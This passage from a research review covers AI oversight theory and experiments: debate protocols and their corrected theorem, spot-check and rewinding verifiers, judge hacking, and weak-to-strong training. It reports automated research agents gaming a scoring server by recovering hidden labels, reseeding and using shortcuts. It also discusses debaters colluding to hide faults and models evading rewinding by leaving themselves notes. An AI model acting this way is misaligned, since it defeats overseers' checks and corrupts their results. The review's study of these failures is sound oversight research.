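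Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She said the protocol does not solve the examples in the original report. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, wondered whether she was underrating the soundness result. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can guard against obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be one, but it is hard to guard against them without also rejecting honest arguments that look similar.

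How much this matters depends on how many true claims have a stable argument behind them, and nobody has measured that. Barnes thinks it plausible that her honest debaters used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks counterexamples are easy to find. One, which she takes from Christiano, is a model that has learned to translate without any paired texts. The model may be right about what a sentence means but have no independent evidence to show a judge.

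### The correction of July 2026

The first version of the paper had a different theorem. According to a footnote in the version of 23 July 2026, the earlier preprint "had an error in the main theorem", caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original three authors.

Both versions limit how much the main claim can change when Bob's probabilities are slightly off. The first version measured his errors in conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given particular answers to earlier ones), while the corrected version uses marginal probabilities (the overall probability of each subclaim).

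The two definitions can allow very different error rates. Suppose that nine tests all truly pass, that the majority decides, and that Bob may be wrong by ten percentage points on each. The old definition caps his error on every test regardless of earlier results, so at worst his errors behave like nine independent events, each with a 10% chance. Five or more of them occur together less than 0.1% of the time. The new definition only requires Bob to keep each test's overall chance of failure at 10%, so he can say that the failures come in groups of five, and the majority then fails 18% of the time.

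In the first version, therefore, a vote made errors shrink at each level up the tree, and the theorem assumed that they at least halved each time (ρ = 1/2). Under the corrected definition, ρ cannot be less than 1 if the subclaims matter at all, because Bob can always have enough of them go wrong together. The footnote does not identify the step that failed, but the weak point in the first version's proof seems to be that Alice can keep Bob's errors small only for the answers that actually come up in a debate, while the definition needed them to be small for every set of answers that might have come up.

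| | First version (June 2025) | Corrected version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limits errors in | conditional probabilities | marginal probabilities |
| ρ in the main theorem | 1/2, so errors shrink at each level | 1 or more, so errors can grow |
| Honest prover's minimum payoff | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Debates needed for a training signal | about n, where the full argument has length n^c | about ρ^d, where the full tree has q^d leaves |
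| Size of the estimator | O(q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²) | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) |

The main loss is generality. The first version claimed a large saving for any argument, including proofs, as long as every human judgement in it had enough independent evidence. For a 1,000-bit question and a full argument of length 1,000³, it claimed a training signal after about a thousand debates instead of a billion. It relied on gathering several pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a vote. Voting no longer helps with proofs, because Bob can make the votes for one step fail together. The saving now depends on finding an argument whose ρ is well below q. The bound on Bob's computation is also worse, by a factor of 256 when q is 8.

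The safety half of the result held up better. It never relied on stability, and a prover still doesn't benefit, on average, from making a false argument to an estimator of limited size. In theory, the correction even helps with proofs. Barnes observed that the first version excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected theorem allows such arguments but counts the full tree against them.

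The error stood for thirteen months. A full translation into Lean, like the one for the 2023 theorem, would have exposed it. The authors did use Lean at some point, since they thank it in the acknowledgements for refusing to accept one author's "incomplete understandings" of earlier drafts. A strength of the theoretical style is that other people could find the mistake by reading, without training anything, and could then say exactly what changed. But anyone who used the theorem as a forecast in the meantime would have expected far too much from voting. Barnes said in 2025 that the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading, and she believed the authors would change it. The corrected version has the same title, although the abstract now describes mitigating the problem.

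### An estimator that training has to find

The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists. The proof starts with arbitrary probabilities for Bob and repeatedly adjusts them. Each adjustment defeats a test that Alice could use to tell his answers from the true ones. A known result about this kind of gradual correction limits the number of adjustments, and therefore the size of Bob's circuit.

But making an adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponentially long to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". Ordinary training would have to reach an equally good estimator another way, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will. In the one attempt so far with the whole protocol, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that small language models learned neither to estimate well nor to exploit bad estimates, though Guan and Hou do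 not think this refutes the theory.

The proof also constructs Bob for one particular Alice, so its guarantee applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. An equilibrium of such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If training changes Alice, the old Bob may no longer be good enough, so in practice Bob would have to keep adapting.

Irving told a commenter that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, need similar knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is the stronger model, she may know where the flaw in her argument is and keep the debate away from it, and the argument for soundness fails. The theorem therefore covers a wide gap between the debaters and the human judge but almost none between the debaters.

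Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that following the protocol to the letter may be too restrictive for training to work. They recommend that experimenters keep four of its features:

1. The prover both breaks up the problem and chooses where to go next, while the estimator only has to express reasonable uncertainty about where a mistake might be.
2. Each round has a reward for consistency between the estimator's old and new figures, and the prover can collect it only by predicting the direction of the error.
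3. In the last round the judge decides directly whether the estimates are right.
4. Training aims at the equilibrium in which the prover leads and the estimator responds.

The first version also suggested using the prover's average payoff to check whether training had worked. If the payoff is below a known threshold, the prover has not found honest arguments that are stable enough. This check works only if the estimator is playing well, since a prover can also earn a high payoff by lying to a poor estimator.

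Irving thinks most experiments since 2018 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments at all. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained human judges who study each debate closely, and to measure success by whether the judge gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a significant margin takes many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones where nobody has time to build an obfuscated argument.

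Pfau proposed a dataset to measure how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge does not, and they debate whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a valid proof that takes a different route, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in this setting.

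## Impossibility results and proofs that need only one AI

An experiment can show that one oversight protocol failed with particular models, but a cleverer protocol may still work. A proof can sometimes rule out a whole family of protocols, including those nobody has tried. The clearest example concerns oversight with a single AI, where the AI is an untrusted prover that tries to convince a weaker verifier.

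Chang and colleagues had already shown that the classical single-prover theorem fails when human judgement is an oracle and the cheat has unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and many cryptographic protocols are secure against cheats with such limits. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that cryptography does not help here. For some tasks that put t questions to a random oracle, the number of questions the verifier must ask grows in proportion to t, even if the verifier can work for much longer than the task takes and exchange many rounds of messages with the prover.

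The argument extends the odd-or-even example. Suppose a task's outcome depends on 10,000 judgements, and changing any one of them would reverse it. If the verifier checks 100 judgements and one has changed, it has about a 1% chance of checking that one. To be right two thirds of the time both before and after the change, it would have to check at least a third of the judgements. A cheating prover needs hardly any extra computing power to exploit this. It runs the honest prover's program with the old answer to the changed question, so its messages are exactly those an honest prover would send in the original case.

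The theorem does not apply to debate because an honest opponent can find the false answer and point to it. A single-AI method that needs fewer judgements must rely on a special property of the task or the judge.

### Tasks with some slack

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) relies on the computation being ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To get a false output accepted, a prover must falsify more than that fraction of the answers, and spot checks can catch this. The verifier only has to stop the prover from changing its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. The paper's simplest protocol for robust tasks has four steps.

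1. The prover carries out the whole task and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different list.
3. It uses a standard cryptographic protocol to prove that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

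If the output is false, the chance that none of the picks finds a false entry is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 judgements, whether the task contains ten thousand judgements or ten million. Running the check seven times brings the chance of missing every false entry below one in a million.

Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that behave like a low-degree polynomial, for which the verifier needs only one query. Two different polynomials of this kind differ at almost every point, so checking one random point will almost always expose a lie. The result is meant for databases, and it requires the verifier to be able to query the polynomial at points that match no real entry. It is hard to see what such a query would mean for a person's judgement.

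Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer isn't worth much. For fragile tasks, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps little with their opening example, a legal contract that is sound only if every clause is. If 101 people vote on each of 1,000 clauses, a cheat can still reverse the verdict by falsifying 51 votes on one clause, about 0.05% of the total. Adding voters barely changes that fraction. The verifier then needs roughly 4,000 judgements, four times as many as one person would make reading the whole contract. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

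### Restoring a saved state

A developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of the fingerprint. The verifier saves the state just after the model has worked out its list, asks for one entry, restores the state, and asks for the next. The model's answer cannot depend on questions it doesn't remember, so it can do no better than a prover that wrote everything down at the start.

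The list also records the ordinary steps between oracle questions, and a spot check could miss a single false step there. The prover therefore encodes its record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference over many positions.

The number of oracle queries is still about 1/ε, but the guarantee now holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues think this matters because recent AI results against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are, make it less prudent to base oversight on such assumptions. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes in storage that the verifier doesn't restore, which is a serious limitation for an agent with access to files and the internet.

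They tested the protocol on handwritten digits, using a classifier of the same design as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle reports whether the classifier, given six pixels of an image, identifies a particular digit. The task is to decide whether the classifier identifies that digit in most of a large number of random six-pixel views. Across 50 images, and tasks ranging from 256 views to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions. Its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

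The saving in running time was much smaller. The verifier was faster than doing the task directly only above about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the task itself. However, Guan and colleagues had computed the classifier's answers beforehand, so each query was a quick table lookup. If a person needed a minute for each answer, asking 76 questions would save three hours even on the smallest task.

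The count of 76 is low largely because of the choice of task. Working back from the protocol's formula gives an ε of about 31%, so nearly a third of the answers could be wrong without changing the majority. A task that could tolerate only 1% wrong answers would need about 2,800 questions for the same confidence. The prover was also an ordinary program, so the result doesn't establish whether a language model could produce such a proof about its own work.

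### Three ways to survive small errors

Doubly-efficient debate with judges who disagree requires a Lipschitz task, the single-AI proofs require robustness, and prover-estimator debate requires stability. Under all three conditions, small errors must not change the verdict much, but what counts as a small error differs.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show that stability is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory, and use this to build a simpler debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If Bob can show that the verdict is too sensitive to errors in those answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule that combines the answers, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

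Suppose a claim about economics is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of them, so a random pick from the 66 finds an error about a quarter of the time, which means ρ = 4. If Alice says only 50 do, Bob can object that one error would reverse the verdict. Over d levels of debate, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so they repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times.

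For any robust task, ρ is at most about 1/ε. In the economics example, 1/ε is about 6 because a uniform spot check wastes some of its picks on papers that Alice never said were supportive.

The table compares the conditions on three tasks. In the voting example, the raters all agree when they answer honestly.

| | Lipschitz (K) | Robustness (1/ε) | Stability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small error is | a slight shift in the probability of every judgement | a small share of answers changed, in any pattern | a small chance of error in each subclaim, possibly all at once |
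| Cost grows with | K² | 1/ε | ρ^d over d levels |
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | about 3 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 1,000 clauses that must all be sound | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same clauses, with 101 raters voting on each | about 3 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |

Voting almost eliminates the problem under the Lipschitz condition but makes it slightly worse under the robustness and stability conditions. The Lipschitz condition treats errors as independent, so 51 wrong votes rarely fall on the same clause. The 2023 protocol can ensure this independence because both debaters contribute to the random numbers. The other two conditions allow a cheat to put all its errors in one place.

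Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better than ρ^d. For a given tree of subclaims with a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step and a different question at each bottom-level node, any checker that is right two thirds of the time needs at least ρ^d/3 oracle queries. This total includes queries by both the judge and an honest Bob. In doubly-efficient debate, a single question is enough for the judge only because Bob has already gone through the whole computation.

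### Does debate assume an honest debater?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether any model can be trusted.

Debate theorists reply that the honesty comes from the incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if a debate rewards honesty, reinforcement learning could teach AI systems to be honest. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to combine theory about the equilibria of training with evidence about what training produces.

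Under the rules of doubly-efficient debate, if two models that care only about winning argue over an unsafe code change, the one arguing that it is unsafe can always win by naming a faulty step. It doesn't need a truthful character to do this, so the objection misstates what the theorems assume about the models' motives.

This objection is stronger when applied to training. The reply holds only if training gets close to the equilibrium and both models keep playing to win. Two copies of one model that share some goal outside the game might both do better by leaving a fault unmentioned. The theorems exclude this case by defining debate as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A single-prover proof doesn't need that assumption, because it is sound whatever the prover wants.

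Some evidence suggests that the incentives work in practice. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained language models on mathematics tasks with an AI judge and found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with training a single model on the judge's rewards. This supports the reply for ordinary training, but not for a model that deliberately avoids playing to win.

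The complaint about equal ability has less force against the new protocol by Li and colleagues. Their Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine, and for a majority vote a few lines of code could play his part. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both sides (best whatever the opponent does), whereas the older prover-estimator guarantee needs a Bob who adapts to Alice. The two camps therefore disagree about very little when arguments are stable. When every answer matters, spot checks save no work, which leaves only a debate whose honest side can work through the entire task. Debate theorists most need to be right about training in this second case.

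### Checking confidential work

An overseer may also have to check an output without seeing the data behind it. For example, a drug company might want to prove that its AI has designed a molecule that passes a set of laboratory tests, while keeping the molecule's structure secret. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this is impossible in general when the tests are a random oracle, even if the verifier can run for at least as long as the whole computation.

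The argument uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. A dishonest prover can pick a random row, pretend that the molecule passed every test, and otherwise behave like an honest prover. To catch it, the verifier has to run a real test on that molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is. Any protocol that reliably catches such provers must therefore reveal the honest prover's molecule too, and this result extends to debate.

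Chiesa and colleagues get around this by having the oracle sign its answers. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the prover can show that it holds a full set of valid signatures without revealing what they are for. The method works for every oracle-aided task with a single prover, under a standard cryptographic assumption. It requires a trusted signer, but neither robustness nor an honest opponent.

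Signatures do not save human labour, however. The prover needs a signed answer to every question in the task, so a human oracle has to answer them all. The method suits databases, laboratories and reward models on trusted hardware better than human reviewers with limited time.

### How little a judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if debate can settle a question efficiently, it can do so with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The 33 bits that a judge reads to check a billion-gate circuit are an instance of this result.

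In the proof, the debaters argue over the judge's own calculation. Suppose the original judge would read a long transcript and run a million-gate calculation on it. Alice and Bob instead debate that calculation in the same way as the billion-gate circuit, and the new judge reads only 23 bits.

A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can consult at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, 2^ℓ must be at least n, so the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random doesn't help in the cases of most interest. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, well above the best known lower bound of about 5n.

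These results suggest that reading time need not limit how far debate scales, at least when the debaters are all-powerful and the questions need no human judgement.

### Judges who are predictably wrong

All these proofs treat the oracle's answer as the truth. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) concerns debaters who exploit a judge's mistakes. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris and his co-authors argue that a judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure and that the worst claims a debater can reach matter more.

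A debate with eight subclaims at each of five levels has 32,768 possible endings. A judge who is right about 99% of them is wrong about 330 or so. A debate that ends at random will reach one of these errors 1% of the time, but a debater who knows where they are and can influence the path may reach one far more often. An honest opponent can't necessarily prevent this because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

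In a robust task, human mistakes on less than a fraction ε of the questions cannot change the outcome, even if everyone makes the same ones. The verifier also picks its questions at random, so the prover cannot influence the choice. But the prover has to report what people would say, including their mistakes. If people are wrong about one question in 200, an AI that gives only true answers will fail a 200-question spot check 63% of the time.

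Larger juries are another possible remedy. Voudouris and his co-authors predict that voting will preserve an error that most jurors share. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested this with panels of AI judges that were copies of one model, some with true background beliefs and some with false ones. The debaters argued for fixed statements, so they could not steer towards the judges' weak points. Panels of three reached 53.8% accuracy by majority vote and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

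## Weak-to-strong experiments and their transfer to real training

The proofs about debate and spot checks treat the supervisor's answers as the truth. Weak-to-strong experiments use a supervisor that is often wrong and measure how much a stronger model can learn from it.

The usual score, PGR, is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0, and one that performs worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

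Because PGR is a ratio, researchers can use it to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. PGR also counts all mistakes equally. If a student judges 70% of code changes correctly, the 30% it gets wrong could include every change with a missing permission check.

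### OpenAI's experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The researchers fine-tuned small models on true labels to serve as weak supervisors. The three tasks were answering yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language benchmarks, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several replies a person preferred. The last task used OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT's reward models.

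Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, although they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. How much they outperformed them varied by task, as did the effect of a wider capability gap between student and supervisor.

| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR from plain training on weak labels | above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | near 0 for the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more across small gaps | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
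| Larger student, same supervisor | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays low |
| What helped most | a confidence term | a chain of intermediate models | extra training on the dialogues |

As the student outgrew its supervisor, weak supervision worked better on the language benchmarks but worse on the chess puzzles, so a forecast based on one task would have contradicted a forecast based on the other. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human preferences would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but they left open why the language results were so much better.

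Their most successful remedy was the confidence term. Ordinary training moves the student's predictions towards the weak labels, and the extra term moves them towards the student's own most likely answer, even when that contradicts the label. If the supervisor labels a film review positive but the student gives "negative" a fairly high probability, the student's prediction can stay negative. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language benchmarks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It also depends on the student's confident predictions usually being right when they contradict the labels, since the term reinforces confident mistakes just as readily.

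For chess, a small model taught the final student through two intermediate models, each teaching a larger one. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off with direct teaching. The same chain helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the dialogues, without showing it which replies people preferred, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR.

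More training on weak labels could also make the student less accurate. When the gap was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires the true labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related pattern mathematically, in which the student improves early and then reaches a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias.

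Burns and colleagues named two disanalogies that could make their results too optimistic. One, which they called "imitation saliency", is that a superhuman model might find it much easier to copy its human supervisor than the students in these experiments found it to copy theirs. Future models will have read a vast amount of human writing and will be very good at predicting what a person would say, errors included. The students had never learned to imitate small language models, and the larger students copied their supervisor's errors less.

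The other disanalogy is "pretraining leakage". The students' pretraining text probably contained human answers to similar questions, so a weak label may only have had to elicit knowledge the student already had. Nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a model to learn from. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a stronger vision model pretrained on unlabelled images. The student did far better than AlexNet, so leakage cannot explain the whole effect, though this experiment does not address imitation.

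They also set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks while they developed their methods. They had worked out the confidence term on smaller models, so its success with the largest student was a modest forecast that came true.

### Nine agents and one score

By 2026, the slow part of this research was people thinking of methods and trying them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, which used two Qwen models as teacher and student, a week of tuning by hand produced a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

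Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few ideas and progressed much more slowly, though they still reached almost three times the human figure.

Many of the successful methods rely heavily on information already in the strong model. One method, which had a PGR of 0.93, searches without labels for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones. The weak labels then determine which end of the pattern means "better". Training gives the most weight to examples on which the pattern and the weak label agree. A final stage adjusts the model so that it rates a pair of replies the same way regardless of their order.

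The figure of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test data. In a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to the maths and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It depended on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

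The agents also found ways to raise the score without doing the task. On maths problems, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which models were more often correct. Others used the scoring server to recover hidden labels, or kept retraining with new random seeds and picked the highest-scoring result. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but they foresaw none of these methods. They disqualified the entries they caught.

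Researchers often look for such shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or of a different difficulty. Wen and colleagues tested on problems from a mathematics competition and on harder programming questions, but some of the shortcuts passed. New problems don't expose the shortcut of choosing the most common answer if that answer is usually right for them too. The shortcut came from how the dataset was built, and the harder questions were presumably built the same way. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to game, and advise testing methods on entirely new datasets.

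### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

According to Anthropic's summary, the production trial tested the agents' most effective method. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, however, it tested a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The method estimates which weak labels are wrong. The strong model is prompted to judge each pair of replies, with several wordings and in both orders, and the method combines these judgments with an estimate of how reliable the weak teacher is on pairs of that kind. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better and is right 70% of the time on such pairs. If the strong model gives B a 90% probability of being better, the combined probability for A is about 21%, and the method in effect reverses the label. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the combined probability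 for A is still 68%, and the label stands. The student trains on these revised labels, and its new judgments then replace the old ones for another round.

On Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of helpfulness preferences, the best version of the method improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences were nearly even, so they corrected few labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences.

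That explanation may well be right, but it was offered after the fact, and nobody has reported an experiment that tests it. It also reveals a weakness of the test bed as a forecasting tool, because the PGR of 0.78 on a small Qwen model depended on that model having clear opinions that were easy to extract. Before training, the researchers could have measured how well Sonnet 4 met that condition, and this would probably have given a better forecast than the PGR.

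### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported much better transfer. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained open models with two to seven billion parameters to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each method's success was measured on benchmarks. Most of the study does not use a weak teacher, but it bears on weak-to-strong research because it uses the same procedure of automated trial and error on small models.

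The score was much harder to game. For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and their score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour they closed. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method also failed if it clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. The agents never saw the test questions, and a second model checked their code before it ran.

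The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had optimised. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all audits run with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

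This is good evidence that testing on several benchmarks at once makes a small experiment a better guide to a larger one. Still, going from 3 billion parameters to 14 billion is a 4.7-fold increase, which is small compared with the move from a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also worked at production scale. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the search ran on the production checkpoint, so no method had to transfer from a smaller model, and the 65% was measured with the same Petri score that the search optimised. The result shows that trial and error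 can work at that scale, but it gives little evidence of how well a test bed predicts production results.

Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether the improvements last through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model normally undergoes. The accepted methods may also have damaged abilities that the study did not measure.

For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

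### Weak labels that match true ones

Some of the strongest weak-to-strong results of 2026 come from discarding most of the weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activity. The student then trains only on the labels predicted to be most reliable.

A 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1% on general knowledge questions when trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher that answered 52.6% correctly, and 87.0% when trained with true labels. In mathematics, a teacher that solved 4% of competition problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% with true answers.

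PGR would overstate these impressive results. The 14-billion-parameter student already scored 79.4% on the knowledge questions before any training, which is equivalent to a PGR of 0.78. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raises the PGR to 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. By their measure, random weak labels recover 87% of the possible improvement and filtered labels recover 101%.

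A figure above 100% is possible because the supposed ceiling is the score from only one way of training on true labels. On chess puzzles, the largest student scored 44.1% when trained on filtered labels from a teacher that solved 6.9%, and 39.9% when trained on the same number of true labels. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the true ones, the student scored 43.6%. So the advantage came almost entirely from the choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier and more consistent. Using each student as the next teacher, in a chain like OpenAI's, raised the final score to 48.2%.

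The result was weaker with another model family, OLMo2, whose largest student reached 41.5% on chess, compared with 54.5% with true labels. The small network also needs some true labels. These can come from an easier dataset in the same format, but the network's predictions got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Another approach copies how a weak model changed during training, instead of copying the model. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, first train a small model with reinforcement learning. They then compare the probability of each response y to a prompt x before and after that training:

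Δ(y | x) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)

One standard form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. When a model is trained optimally this way, its Δ equals the reward divided by a constant, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Δ computed from the two versions of the small model can therefore serve as the reward for training the large model.

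Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's chance of checking its work from 10% to 30%, and the large model already checks its work 40% of the time. Imitating the small model would pull the large one down towards 30%. If the penalty has a weight of 1, applying the small model's change instead multiplies the large model's odds of checking by the same factor as the small model's, which raises its chance from 40% to 72%.

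The experiments supported this reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 56.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its score fell to about 50% when it imitated a weaker teacher, which solved 51.3%, but rose to 63.1% when it learned from the teacher's change instead. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method, which takes the difference between a stronger and a weaker model and applies it to the student.

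The small model in Feng and colleagues' work had learned from problems with checkable answers. The method is a useful and efficient way to transfer good supervision from a small model to a large one, but it does not create good supervision where none existed.

Weak models can also act as critics. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, then train the strong model to do as well without the comment as with it. On an instruction-following test, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 difficult science questions, a smaller model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. This method also uses the true answers, because it keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct.

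All three methods depend on reliable answers, whether in an easier dataset, in the small model's training or in the filter for comments. This makes them promising for tasks that resemble ones with checkable answers. The reviewer with 40,000 lines of code could perhaps train a trust function on small changes that experts have checked thoroughly, but would have to assume that it also works on large ones.

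### From one experiment to the next

In 2023, Burns and colleagues asked whether researchers could use scaling laws to extrapolate a method's errors across many orders of magnitude, and whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable when another model was trained against it with reinforcement learning. The later experiments support forecasts from one model to another a few times larger, and from several benchmarks to another of the same kind. They give much less support to forecasts about new kinds of tasks or production models. Wen and colleagues applied two methods to new tasks. The weaker method succeeded on maths but failed on code, and only its dependence on the student's initial guesses explained the difference.

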